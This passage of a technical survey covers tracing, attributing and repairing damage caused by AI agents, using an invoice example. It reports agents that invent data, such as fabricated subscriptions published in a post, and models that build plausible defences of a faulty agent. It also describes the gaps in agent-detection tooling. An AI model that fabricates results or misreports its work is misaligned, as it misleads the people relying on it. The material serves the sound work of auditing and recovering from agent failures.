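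| Scope | In the invoice example | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-local | The agent's context window and private files | Only that agent |
| Orchestrator | The plan, and the status of each subtask | The orchestrator |
| External | The invoices table, the mailbox, an outside website | Other agents and outside users as well |

Let R(a) be everything that task a reads and W(a) everything it writes. Tasks a and b conflict if one writes an item that the other reads or writes:

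W(a) ∩ (R(b) ∪ W(b)) ≠ ∅, or W(b) ∩ R(a) ≠ ∅

The orchestrator should run conflicting tasks in a definite order, and it can run other tasks at the same time. The read and write sets used to identify conflicts also help with tracing, because they connect one agent's write to every task that read it.

Nobody knows an agent's footprint in advance, so Mraz and colleagues suggest recording everything it observes through its tool calls and task inputs. A search also counts as a read of whatever could have matched. If the agent looks for overdue invoices and finds none, its next step depends on there being none, so a new overdue invoice would conflict with that step.

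This rule works better for reads than for writes. The `sed` command changed the 1,700 invoice without showing the agent anything, so a record of what the agent observed would omit that change. The write set has to come from the file system, the database or the outside service, and a website the company doesn't control may not provide one. Recording every read also creates a large footprint. Mraz and colleagues leave open whether to track whole files, functions or something else, and tracking whole files would produce many false conflicts.

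They take their main example from Django, a widely used framework for building websites. A class called Signal accepted an argument, `providing_args`, that developers wanted to remove. One task deletes it from the class, and three parallel tasks then update the code and tests in different parts of the project. Two things go wrong:

- **A lost update.** Two of the parallel tasks change the same shared test file, and one version silently overwrites the other. The tests still pass, but some run with the wrong setup or no longer check what they should.
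- **A stale read.** One parallel task relies on a stored attribute that the earlier task has deleted. The tasks ran in the planned order, but the plan didn't include this dependency, and the problem appears only when the final tests fail.

In both cases, each agent's log shows a completed task. In another of their examples, two agents edit different files. One finds no references to an old definition and removes it, while the other sees the definition and adds a reference to it. Merge software finds no overlapping edits, but the result is broken. Tracing the fault to its source requires a record of what each agent had read, because neither edit looks wrong in isolation.

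Mraz and colleagues also ran four coding tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and averaged the results over five runs. For the Django task, they started with a plan written by a person.

| How the agents worked | Outcome | Time compared with working in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| One after another | Success | 100% |
| In parallel, in the planned task order | Conflicts and errors | About 60% |
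| In parallel, with conflicting tasks also in order | Success | About 81% |

The order in the last row came from giving the failed plan back to the planning model, which then identified the missing dependencies. The experiment therefore shows that knowing the dependencies helps, but not that software can detect them before something fails. On the easiest task, later agents repaired earlier faults even without coordination, probably because the instructions included the important dependencies. Four tasks are too few to estimate how often such conflicts happen in practice, and nobody has built the full system yet.

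### Which version the agent saw

When agents work at the same time, an investigator can trace a value to the wrong source even with a complete history of the row. Suppose the first agent is adding a 10% late fee to i2 while a second agent corrects its amount.

| Time | Event | i2 in the database |
|---|---|---|
| 16:00 | First agent reads i2 | 700 |
| 16:01 | Second agent corrects i2 | 750 |
| 16:02 | First agent writes 770 | 770 |

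The right amount would have been 825. The row's history shows 700, 750 and 770, as if the first agent had started from 750. In fact, it calculated 770 from the older value. PROV can express this difference, with v1, v2 and v3 for the three amounts:

```
wasDerivedFrom(i2_v3, i2_v1)
wasInvalidatedBy(i2_v2, update3)
```

The database can supply the second line, but the first requires a record of which version the agent read. If the 700 was wrong, tracing only the row's history forward would make it seem that the correction at 16:01 ended the error, even though the 770 still derives from the 700.

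An agent may also have seen several versions of the same figure. If the second agent had sent a message about its correction, the first agent's context window would have contained both 700 and 750. The safe default would link the 770 to both, although, judging by the arithmetic, it probably came from 700. Most outputs can't be checked this easily.

A result can combine values that never existed together. Suppose an agent reads invoice i1 as 400. Another agent then moves 100 from i1 to i2 in one transaction, which changes i1 from 400 to 300 and i2 from 700 to 800. The first agent then reads i2 as 800 and reports a total of 1,200. The true total was 1,100 before and after the transfer, so no single version of the table gives 1,200. The record therefore needs to include the table version for each read, because one timestamp for the whole task would be misleading.

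With a typed tool, the agent can make its write conditional on what it read, which Mraz and colleagues also recommend. If the table has a version column that increases with every update, the late fee becomes:

```
UPDATE invoices SET amount = 770, version = version + 1
WHERE id = 'i2' AND version = 1;
```

After the correction, the version is 2, so the command changes nothing and the agent has to read the invoice again. The command also records which version the agent relied on. A shell command has no version check unless someone adds one. An agent might also read a file that another agent has only half written. A web page may show values from several minutes ago without any version number.

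### Agents that nobody registered

A company may not know about every agent it runs, because employees can install agents themselves or write one in a few dozen lines of code. Such an agent has its user's permissions, and the company may have no log of its tool calls. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor's estimate, based on its own customers, that security teams see only about a third of the AI software their organisations use.

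They examined which traces these agents leave on Windows computers.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Company network | A connection to a model provider | Laptops outside the network, models that run locally |
| List of installed software | Commercial agents | Home-made scripts |
| Process tree (which program started which) | A connected program that runs shell commands | Whether the program it connects to is a model |
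| Configuration files | Agent settings and MCP servers | Some settings stored with individual projects |

A program that gets instructions from a model and runs commands can behave exactly like one that contacts an ordinary web service and runs commands. Canale and Soulis call such a pair behavioural twins. To tell them apart, their software, Agent Detector, considers both how a program behaves and which service it contacts. They ran a small test five times on one workstation, with 12 artificial agents, 3 other AI components and 9 harmless programs. Agent Detector detected every agent in most runs and flagged none of the harmless twins, while two simple rules based on behaviour flagged all of them. It missed agents that ran only briefly and those inside WSL 2, a Linux environment within Windows.

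Agent Detector is meant to run once an hour, so it can miss brief activity. Some model providers share network addresses with unrelated services, and the tool can identify these providers only while Windows caches their domain names, which is one to five minutes. It detected an agent that worked intermittently in about one scan in three. If the scans were independent, eight of them would miss that agent only about 4% of the time ((2/3)⁸ ≈ 0.04). But an agent that ran once, for the few seconds it took to change i2, could easily leave no sign by the next scan.

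Agent Detector reads configuration files, but to protect users' privacy it doesn't read content such as prompts. At best, an investigator learns from it that a certain agent was on the accountant's laptop around the time of the bad write. That is a reason to look for the agent's own log on the laptop, but it doesn't show that the agent changed i2.

Scripts that agents leave behind make the problem larger. Canale and Soulis model the number of unapproved programs, X, from one month to the next:

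X(next month) = (1 − δ + σφ) · X(this month) + new programs from people using agents

Here δ is the share of programs that the company removes or abandons each month, φ is the share that are themselves agents, and σ is the number of new programs each agent creates. If σφ is greater than δ, the total number of programs grows exponentially. Nobody has measured σ, so the model can't predict whether this will happen in any real company.

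A company can also start from the database. If every approved agent's tools save their calls in `agent_calls`, a query can list invoice changes with no matching row there. The list will include changes by people, scheduled scripts and unregistered agents. Separate database accounts for approved tools and scheduled jobs would let an investigator exclude their changes. The remaining changes under the accountant's own account may still include some by an unregistered agent.

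## Deciding which action caused the damage

The path from i1 to A's hold shows only that i1 could have influenced the hold, since the 7,000 alone would have put A on hold. To decide whether an action was a cause, an investigator has to compare what happened with what would have happened without that action.

*The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers* (Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2010) made this comparison precise for database queries. Its example query lists the genres of all films by directors named Burton. A fan of Tim Burton's dark fantasies would be surprised to find "Music" and "Musical" on the list, and the lineage of these two results contains 137 rows.

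They call a row a counterfactual cause of a result if removing that row alone makes the result disappear. A row is an actual cause if it would become a counterfactual cause after the removal of some set of other rows. Its responsibility is

1 / (1 + k)

where k is the size of the smallest such set. A row that isn't a cause scores 0. The film *Sweeney Todd*, Tim Burton's only musical, scores 1/3 for "Musical", because two other directors named Burton would have to go before the result depended on it. *Manon Lescaut*, by the much less famous Humphrey Burton, scores 1/5. All three directors score 1/3, which reveals that the query mixed up several people.

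The user decides which rows can count as causes, so an investigator could limit them to rows that AI agents wrote. For queries that only join and filter tables, the database can find all the causes by running another query. According to *Query-Answer Causality in Databases* (2015), deciding whether a row is a cause is also feasible for unions of such queries. Scores can be much harder to compute, and for some joins the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

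A's hold depends on a sum, which these queries don't include, and the agent's invoice needs correcting rather than removing. But the score also works for changed values. Chockler and Halpern introduced it in *Responsibility and Blame*, where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before this one changes the outcome. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each vote for the winner scores 1. If the result is 11–0, five other votes would have to change first, so each scores 1/6.

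In the invoice example, the correct amounts are 400 for i1 and 700 for i2. Suppose that in some cases another agent has also changed i1.

| Wrong amounts | A's total | After correcting only i1 | After correcting only i2 | Score of each wrong change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i2 at 7,000 | 7,400 | – | 1,100, no hold | 1 |
| i1 at 6,000, i2 at 7,000 | 13,000 | 7,400, hold | 6,700, hold | 1/2 |
| i1 at 3,000, i2 at 2,500 | 5,500 | 2,900, no hold | 3,700, no hold | 1 |

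The scores aren't shares of the damage. In the last row they add up to 2 because the hold required both errors. In the middle row the scores are lower, even though the amounts are further from the correct values, because either error alone was enough to cause the hold.

The result also depends on what the investigator compares the agent's action with. Suppose the correct amount of i2 had been 5,500. Removing the invoice would lift the hold on A, so the row is a cause of the hold. But the agent's change to the row is not a cause, because correcting the amount would leave A's total at 5,900 and A still on hold. To judge the agent's action, the investigator should compare the 7,000 with the correct amount.

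Checking whether the damage would have happened without an action can also clear an action that did cause it. Chockler and Halpern use a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle. Their definition still makes Suzy's throw a cause, with a score of 1/2, and gives Billy's throw 0, as long as the model of the events includes whose rock hit. Similarly, two agents might read the same wrong PDF. One sets i2 to 7,000, and the other is about to do so when it finds the amount already there. Only the database's history shows which agent made the change.

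### Cause and blame

An action can score 1 even if no one is to blame for it. If the first agent accurately copied 7,000 from a PDF that should have contained 700, the PDF and the tool call both score 1, because a correct amount in either place would have prevented the hold.

Chockler and Halpern define an actor's degree of blame as the actor's expected responsibility across the situations the actor thought possible before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. One has live bullets and the others have blanks, but none of them knows who has the live bullets. The marksman with live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the rest have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

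A log of an AI agent's context window is the best available evidence of what information the agent had. Suppose the window contained only the PDF, and 1 in 100 such PDFs has a wrong amount. The agent's degree of blame for a wrongful hold is then 0.01. If the window also contained an email with the amount 700, and both sources seemed equally reliable, the degree is 0.5. The provenance record can show whether the email was there, but somebody still has to estimate the probabilities. Chockler and Halpern suggest that what the actor should have known may matter more for legal purposes. They deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, so their measure doesn't take into account that the agent could have asked the accountant.

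In practice, companies usually need to know which person or organisation is answerable. The position paper *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* starts from a party's causal contribution:

contribution = P(harm in the actual run) − P(harm in the same run without the party's decisions)

A party's responsibility is proportional to this difference if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and is 0 otherwise. The rest goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through certification or monitoring. This works for a single error, but not when either of two errors would have been enough to cause the harm. If different people are responsible for the 6,000 and the 7,000, the hold would still have happened if only one of them had decided differently. Each person's contribution is therefore 1 − 1 = 0, and neither is held responsible. Chockler and Halpern's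 score gives each change 1/2.

An agent may also have followed a wrong instruction. If the accountant typed 7,000 by mistake, the instruction and the tool call again both score 1, and someone has to decide whether the agent should have questioned the instruction. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes AutoTriage, a system that similarly decides whether a programming task failed because the agent was at fault or because the task was defective. The best version used GPT-5.2 Codex and could run code in an isolated environment. Its agreement with human judges was 0.833 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.929 among the humans. Weaker models too often blamed the task and constructed plausible defences of the agent. A company that used a weak model to investigate the bad write might therefore blame the accountant too readily.

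Human approval is a cause only if a refusal would have stopped the action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, which can record a rejection without preventing the action. The company can find out which it has by rejecting a harmless change in a test system and checking whether the tool still runs.

Even with an effective gate, the person who approved the change may deserve little blame. If the screen showed only "Update invoice i2?", without the old and new amounts, the clerk could not have noticed the error. Jarmak points out that reviewers can appear ineffective because the interface did not show them the evidence they needed. The company should therefore store what the clerk saw as well as the approval.

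### Changing one step and running again

The most direct way to test a suspected cause is a replay:

1. Restore the data and files to their state just before the suspect step.
2. Change that step, for example from 7,000 to 700.
3. Run the later steps again.
4. Compare the result with the original.

This usually gives a clear answer with ordinary software, because the nightly job and the credit check produce the same output whenever they get the same input.

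A language model's output varies from run to run or, as a heading in Jarmak's monograph puts it, "One run is one draw". Suppose an investigator suspects that a confusing PDF led the agent to write 7,000, reruns the model call without it, and gets the correct amount, 700. If the model gets the amount wrong in only 3 of 10 runs with the PDF, this result is weak evidence that the PDF caused the error, because most reruns would have produced 700 even with the PDF included.

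The investigator should therefore run the call many times both with and without the PDF. Suppose these are the results:

| Context | Runs | Wrong amount |
|---|---|---|
| With the PDF | 20 | 14 |
| Without the PDF | 20 | 2 |

The difference is 60 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36 to 84. This is an estimate of the PDF's causal contribution, as the position paper defines it. If 70% and 10% are the true rates, then of every 100 runs with the PDF, 70 go wrong, and at most 10 of those would have gone wrong without it. So at least 60 of the 70 went wrong because of the PDF. If nothing else is known about the original run, the probability that it went wrong because of the PDF is at least 86%.

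Repeated runs can't prove that a source was harmless either. If all 20 runs with the PDF gave the right amount, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, since a rate of 14% would produce 20 correct runs about one time in twenty. The runs must also use the same model and settings as the original, which may be impossible if the provider has withdrawn the model. (Searching for the minimal text that reproduces an answer tests something else, namely what would have been enough to produce it.)

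Replaying logged model outputs removes the variation. Instead of calling the model, the software returns the recorded response, so the investigator can show exactly how the request to set i2 to 7,000 led to the hold. But this doesn't explain why the model made the request. Recorded responses may also stop making sense once the investigator changes a step. If i2 is corrected, for example, the hold list no longer contains A, but the second agent's recorded response would still tell A about a hold. In *FALAT*, Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore define their counterfactual test so that the steps before the change stay the same and the steps after it may adapt.

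The outside world will have changed too. The credit service may have replaced the hold list, and new messages may have arrived in the mailbox. A replay on the live systems could also send A another email. Using recorded tool results avoids both problems until the agent makes a call it didn't make originally. That call has no recorded result, so the investigator has to supply one or use a test copy of the system.

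In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a complete test copy for a benchmark of agents that operate desktop computers. They restored a saved state of the machine, turned off automatic updates and notifications, and replayed the agent's recorded clicks and commands. They kept a case only if the machine ended up in the recorded state. A company can do this only if it can restore every system that the agent touched.

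### Finding the decisive step in a log

Replaying every step takes a lot of computation. At 20 reruns per step, a 60-step log would need 1,200 reruns. Researchers have therefore tested whether software can read the log and find the decisive error, usually defined as the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

Much of this work uses Who&When, a 2025 benchmark with 184 logs of failed runs by teams of AI agents. For each log, people labelled the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason for the failure. Logs from automatically generated teams average 9 steps, and those from hand-crafted teams average 29. TRAIL, another 2025 benchmark, provides human-annotated logs and a classification of errors.

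Early results were poor, and *AgenTracer* describes the accuracy of leading reasoning models on failure attribution as generally below 10%. Its solution was a small model trained on failures whose causes were known from replays and deliberately injected faults. On Who&When, this model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet by up to 18.18%.

Newer models do much better without special training. The first three rows below come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The others are the best results from FALAT and *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

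| Method | Exact step, generated teams | Exact step, hand-crafted teams | Exact step, all 184 logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, direct prompting | 52.4% | 35.7% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8, direct prompting | 46.0% | 39.3% | – |
| Claude Opus 5, direct prompting | 50.8% | 35.7% | – |
| FALAT | 46.0% | 29.1% | – |
| DeFA | – | – | 52.7% |

FALAT used older models, so its lower scores don't show that its method is worse than direct prompting. Zheng and colleagues' scores for the hand-crafted teams are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests that they tested on only 28 of those logs. If so, getting one more log right or wrong would change a score by 3.6 percentage points.

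Accuracy is higher for naming the responsible agent than for naming the exact step. DeFA reached 72.3%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 82.1% on the hand-crafted teams. But *DCFA* (2026) warns that agent accuracy can be inflated when a team has few agents, and it reports only step accuracy. The exact step is also more useful for tracing damage because it leads to a particular tool call.

DeFA and FALAT both use dependency graphs. DeFA first links related steps in a log, such as a tool request and its result, or a calculation and the value it used. A model then marks suspicious steps and traces where each problem came from and whether later steps adopted, amplified or corrected it. Finally, a model compares the candidate steps and judges whether a correct alternative was possible at each one and would have made the run succeed. DeFA doesn't rerun anything, so this last judgment is a prediction.

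In one of the Who&When logs, the agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. Step 12 retrieved a correct table. Step 16 compared the lists but left out *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth in the table, and included the film below it instead. Step 19 then gave the answer as five instead of six. A backward trace from the answer finds all three steps. DeFA compared the table with how step 16 used it and correctly chose step 16 as the source of the error.

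To find out whether the graphs help, Deng and colleagues removed parts of the system while using the same model, GLM-5.2:

| Version | Exact step | Labelled step was among the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Full DeFA | 52.7% | 83.2% |
| Final judgment without the links that show how errors spread | 40.2% | 83.2% |
| No dependency graphs | 36.4% | 73.4% |

The second row is the most informative because the model had the same candidates and evidence as in the full version and lacked only the links. When Deng and colleagues gave the same model each whole log in one prompt, it found the right step in 17.9% of cases. The strongest rival method reached 43.5%. But for logs of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA's accuracy was only 17.2%.

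FALAT also classifies each link between steps. It usually drops a step from the search if a later step corrected its mistake or nothing used its result. If a step only builds on a corrupted value, FALAT labels it a carrier and moves back to the source. Before looking for suspicious steps, FALAT works out how an agent should solve the task, without reading the intermediate steps. Otherwise, later steps that fit an early mistake could make that mistake look reasonable.

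Dependency graphs don't always help. *ASCon* (2026) trained a model on simple graphs of the steps and agents, then replaced the links with dependencies inferred by a language model. Step accuracy fell by about 6% on programming and mathematics tasks and didn't consistently improve elsewhere. The paper suggests that the inferred links may be too noisy or too broad. The experiments didn't test links recorded during the run, which might work better.

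A model's internal activations may also contain information about an error that is missing from its answers. Zheng and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the activations of small models with up to 7 billion parameters. For Qwen 7B, the best prompting method found the right step in 14.3% of the logs from generated teams, and the probe found it in 47.6%. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled logs and could have learned patterns in the benchmark, such as where errors tend to occur.

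Some of the low scores may reflect disagreement about the right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who independently annotated 289 logs differed on which step caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might think the agent should have searched the web first and blame its decision to write code, while another accepts that decision and blames a later mistake. The paper therefore ranks steps by how many experts chose them. It also reports that when models were asked several times, their range of answers matched the experts' different views well. An investigator could treat the steps a model names across repeated attempts as candidates to test by replay.

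*Who&When Pro* avoids the labelling problem by creating failures with known causes. It replays the beginning of a successful run exactly and then injects one error, a method that produced 12,326 failed runs. On 300 of the text logs, DeFA found the exact step in 80.3% of cases, compared with 69.7% for the same model with a single prompt. These scores are much higher than those on Who&When, which suggests that injected errors are easier to find than natural ones, though the logs also differ in other ways.

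### An error that surfaced 50 steps later

Hu and colleagues' benchmark comes closer to the invoice problem because its agents change files and application data. In one case, a user asked an agent to find all recurring charges in a bank account, write a memo about the most expensive ones and post an update about them. The agent used the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and the applications were test versions:

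| Step | Application | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Gringotts (banking) | Reached a list of seven automatic payments but opened none |
| 14 | Gringotts | Viewed only the investments, concluded that it had covered the charges, and left |
| 32 | Writer (documents) | Invented four subscriptions, with prices |
| 54 | Writer | Saved the invented list |
| 63 | LockedIn (professional network) | Copied the list into a post |
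| 64 | LockedIn | Published the post |

The error became identifiable only at step 64, which was 50 steps after the labelled cause. The agent could see only the 20 most recent screenshots, so the bank's pages had long since left its context window.

A provenance graph would connect the post to the memo and to the model's output at step 32. The lack of any link from the invented charges to the bank's payment records would be a useful warning. But the mistake at step 14 was an omission that wrote no data, so a trace can reach it only through what remained in the model's context. Hu and colleagues chose step 14 because they define the root cause as the earliest action that the agent didn't undo and without which it could still have solved the task. Someone else could reasonably choose step 32, since the agent could still have returned to the bank instead of inventing the charges.

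The full benchmark contains 619 failures by six models on 184 tasks. Only 19.1% of the errors were slips such as clicking the wrong button. Most were mistakes in perception, planning, or deciding when to stop, and these usually left the screen looking normal. The median error stayed hidden for 17 steps, and 60% surfaced only at the final step.

From these failures, Hu and colleagues built 2,250 test cases in which an agent takes over 0 to 25 steps after its own error. Each agent took over only its own failures, and ran each of those cases once at each of three levels of help:

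| What the agent knew | Recovered, all cases | Recovered, GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the error | 102 of 2,250 (4.5%) | 69 of 383 (18.0%) |
| That an error had occurred | 145 (6.4%) | 93 (24.3%) |
| The error's step, application and type | 226 (10.0%) | 141 (36.8%) |

Tracing has practical value because knowing where the error began helped the three strongest models more than a general warning did. In 1,539 cases, the error had crossed into another application. Without help, the agents went back to the application where it began in only 33% of these cases and worked on later outputs in the rest. Knowing the location raised this share to 93%. No agent recovered without going back, and only about one in ten of those that went back recovered.

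Hu and colleagues also report that no agent recovered without help 25 steps after an error, when the relevant screenshot was no longer visible, and they see the lost screenshot as a key reason. The evidence that recovery dropped suddenly at 25 steps is limited, though, because agents recovered in only 5 of 247 cases at 20 steps, and the three strongest models had only 19 cases between them at 25 steps.

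Who&When starts from failed tasks, typically with an incorrect final answer, and looks for the step that caused the failure. It doesn't measure what else the agent changed. Hu and colleagues do check saved files and application data, but they include only runs that failed the assigned task, and they stop when the agent does, so they don't follow the data into a nightly job or a credit check. In the invoice example, the first agent's run would probably have counted as a success, because the tool accepted the 7,000 and the hold appeared only the next morning, in another system.

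## Using the record to repair what was affected

The company now knows that the first agent's tool call caused A's hold, and it has to repair the damage without undoing anyone else's work. Suppose a clerk adds a valid new invoice for A, i4 for 250, at 10:00 the next morning, and A phones at 11:00.

Restoring last night's backup would delete i4. It wouldn't correct i2, because the agent had already written the 7,000 that afternoon. The backup from one night earlier has the right amount, but restoring it would also lose B's new postal address, which the first agent entered one minute after the bad write.

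Selective repair changes only the affected set, starting at the source.

| Affected item | Repair | Result |
|---|---|---|
| i2 | Correct the amount | 700 |
| Warehouse copy | Copy the invoices again | i2 at 700, and the new i4 |
| A's total | Add up A's invoices again | 400 + 700 + 250 = 1,350 |
| Hold on A | Repeat the credit check | No hold, since 1,350 is below 5,000 |
| Summary | Write a new version | A no longer listed |
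| Email to A | Send a correction | A has both emails |

A total recomputed before someone corrects i2 would be wrong again. If the warehouse also keeps each night's totals for a monthly report, the correct figure for last night is 1,100, since i4 didn't exist yet.

Repeating the credit check is safer than deleting the hold. If i4 had been for 4,500, A's total would be 5,600 and the hold would be justified, though for a different reason.

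The email can't be erased, so it needs compensation, which means a new action that offsets it. A second email can explain the mistake, but it can't bring back an order that A has since placed with a competitor.

Restoring the old amount isn't always enough for i2 either. Suppose a clerk had added a 10% late fee at 09:00, making the invoice 7,700. Setting it back to 700 would lose the fee. The right amount is 770, which the company gets by restoring the 700 and then applying the fee again.

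### Undoing one action and rerunning what depended on it

Computer security researchers have automated this kind of repair for machines that an intruder has broken into. In 2010, Kim, Wang and colleagues, in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, presented Retro, a system for Linux. During normal operation, Retro takes periodic copies of the file system and logs what each process reads and writes. An administrator later names the unwanted action, and the repair proceeds as follows:

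1. Retro restores the files that the action changed and replaces the action with one that does nothing.
2. It goes through the later actions that used those files, in time order, and compares each action's inputs with the original ones.
3. If the inputs are equivalent, it normally skips the action. Otherwise it reruns the action and follows the new outputs in the same way.

In Kim and colleagues' main example, an attacker adds an account to the password file. The administrator then adds an account for Alice, who logs in. The repair later changes the password file, which the login program had read, so Retro reruns only the function that looks up Alice's entry. The function returns the same entry as before, so Retro does not rerun the rest of the login. In a test where an attacker had changed the administrator's password, comparing results in this way reduced the repair from 430 processes and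 274 files to one process and four files.

Rerunning an action can also create new differences. With the attacker's account gone, the command that added Alice would have given Alice a different user number, and Retro would have had to rerun Alice's whole session. Kim and colleagues therefore made the command try the original number first. A company that reruns invoice creation would need a similar rule, or invoice i4 could get a different number.

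Retro recovered from all ten attacks in the tests without undoing legitimate work. Six repairs needed no human help. In two, a user had to confirm that a login belonged to the attacker, and in the other two, people had to redo some operations by hand. If a user would have seen different output without the attack, Retro emails the user a comparison, which is a form of compensation.

The overhead and log size depend on the workload. A website for submitting conference papers had 35% overhead and produced 4 GB of logs a day. For two extreme workloads, the overhead was 89% and 127%, with 100 to 150 GB of logs a day. Repair was fast when the damage was small. One repair took 0.3 seconds with a short log and 4.7 seconds with a log about 10,000 times as large.

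*Intrusion recovery for database-backed web applications* (Chandra, Kim and colleagues, 2011) describes Warp, which applies the same approach to web applications that store their data in a database. Warp logs each web request with its database queries and keeps every version of every row. To undo a request, it rolls back the rows that the request changed and reruns later requests whose queries might have read them. This should also catch a query whose result depends on a row being absent, such as one that lists customers without open invoices. On MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, Warp reduced throughput by 24% to 27% and needed 2 to 3.2 GB of storage a day.

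Warp also lets administrators apply a security patch retroactively, without first finding the attacks the patch would have stopped. The same approach could help with the agent's scheduled script that read "700,0" as 7,000. The company could replace the script with a corrected version, rerun it on each week's file, and see which invoices change.

Warp and Retro both depend on identifying which changes belong to the unwanted action. *Ancora* (2025) points out that this is difficult when a server handles many requests at once. Ancora, a newer system, starts by isolating the operating-system calls that a single malicious request triggered, without invasive changes to the application. A company has the same difficulty identifying changes when several agents share one database account.

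### Repair across separate services

The credit service may belong to another company, which won't let a customer roll back its database. Aire, the system in Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich (2013), in *Asynchronous intrusion recovery for interconnected web services*, therefore has each service repair itself and then notify the others. During normal operation, Aire gives every request and response an identifier, which the other side stores. After an error, the services can use these identifiers in four kinds of repair message:

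| Message | Purpose | If the company sends its totals to a credit service |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | Correct an earlier request | A's total was 1,100, not 7,400 |
| Delete | Cancel an earlier request | The company should not have sent a total for a closed account |
| Create | Add a request that was missing | The company should also have sent C's total that night |
| Replace response | Correct an earlier answer | The credit service returns a hold list without A |

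In a "create" message, the sender names two of its earlier requests to the receiving service, and the new request belongs between them. The sender can't just give a time because the services have no common clock.

If a service is offline, repair messages for it stay in a queue while the other services continue. Each service can accept or reject the repairs it receives, since otherwise an attacker could use the messages to alter its history.

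For a time, some services will have corrected data before others do. Aire requires a repair to look like an ordinary change by another user, which most programs already have to handle. If a service guarantees that it never deletes old versions, the repair adds a new branch to the version history and makes it current, so the wrong version remains available as evidence.

Chandra and colleagues knew of no significant attack that had spread between services in this way, so they built four. In one, a wrong setting in a login service let an attacker sign up to a forum as someone else and post code, which the forum copied to a code-sharing site. After the administrator cancelled the request that had changed the setting, Aire removed the attacker's account, the post and the copied code. On the forum, it reran 105 of 2,196 requests in 84 seconds, compared with 178 seconds for the original workload.

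The forum had also sent its daily summary email with the attacker's question in it. Aire couldn't recall the email, so it sent the corrected text to the forum's administrator. Similarly, a system repairing A's email would show a clerk the original notice beside the corrected hold list and let the clerk write to A.

Aire added 19% to 30% to the forum's processing load and stored 6 to 9 KB per request. Adapting an application took fewer than 100 lines of server-side code. But every service along the path has to run Aire. If one doesn't, the repair stops there and an administrator gets a notice. Aire also can't change what someone remembers reading, such as a wrong total that a bank employee has already seen.

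### When the dependent step was a model's decision

Aire's repair is certain to finish only if a rerun with the same inputs gives the same result. Otherwise, the repair could keep changing messages it had already corrected. For ordinary programs, Warp and Aire make reruns consistent by recording anything that varies between runs and replaying it.

Once the repair has changed the hold list, the second agent's logged response can't be reused. The agent has to write its summary again, and other parts of it may change. If nine other customers are still on the list, correcting one total could introduce new errors, such as a summary that leaves one of them out or an email to someone the agent hadn't emailed before.

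It is also harder to tell when a change doesn't matter. Retro could rerun one small function to confirm that Alice's entry was the same. With a model, no function returns just the part of the prompt that affected its decision. If A's name disappears from a prompt that covers ten customers, the decisions about all ten become uncertain. Handling each customer in a fresh context would avoid this.

Rerunning the agent's database commands doesn't help if the agent did the calculation itself. Suppose an agent had read the total of 7,400, worked out a 1% charge and run this command:

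```
INSERT INTO invoices VALUES ('i5', 'A', 74);
```

The correct charge is 11, but rerunning the command after the repair would insert 74 again. If the command had told the database to calculate 1% of A's total, a rerun would give the right amount.

Zhang concludes that transactions written by an agent can't be recovered by redoing the work, which leaves undo, compensation and limits on what the agent can reach. According to Zhang, undo fails mostly at identifying which state to restore.

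A company can still use a model during repair if it treats the model's output as a new decision. The model could draft a new summary but have no permission to send or save anything, and a clerk could compare the draft with the original.

### Delaying effects until the work is settled

The company would have less to repair if the email had gone out later. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for AI agents that groups related tool calls into a transaction and handles each effect according to whether it can be undone or delayed.

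| Type of effect | Example | During the work | If the work fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Database write, hotel booking | Happens at once | Atomix runs a compensating action |
| Bufferable | Local file write | Waits | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible | Email, money transfer | Waits | Atomix never sends it |

When an agent sends an email, for example, Atomix reports that the email is queued and releases it only when the whole transaction commits.

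Atomix also has to prevent a transaction from committing on outdated data. It numbers transactions in order and keeps a marker, called a frontier, for each resource, such as invoice i2. The orchestrator moves the frontier forward once no earlier work on that resource can still arrive. A transaction T with the number e(T) commits only if

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T read or changed.

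Suppose transaction 11 is correcting i2 when transaction 12 tries to add a late fee to it. Transaction 12 has to wait. If 11 changes the amount that 12 had read, Atomix cancels 12 and the agent's software tries it again.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested five situations in which a workflow should not send its email, such as a failed tool call or a timeout, with 100 trials of each:

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
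|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation afterwards | 400 |
| Replay from a saved checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email tool wrongly classified | 300 |

Every method delivered all 500 emails it should have sent. Two older methods also sent no wrong emails, but they required 50 and 30 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

Atomix has less of an advantage in recovering from technical faults. On retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, the researchers gave each tool call a 30% chance of failing. With Atomix, 17 of 30 tasks (57%) succeeded without leaving unwanted effects. Replay from a checkpoint did about as well, with 16 (53%), while six other methods managed between 0% and 7%.

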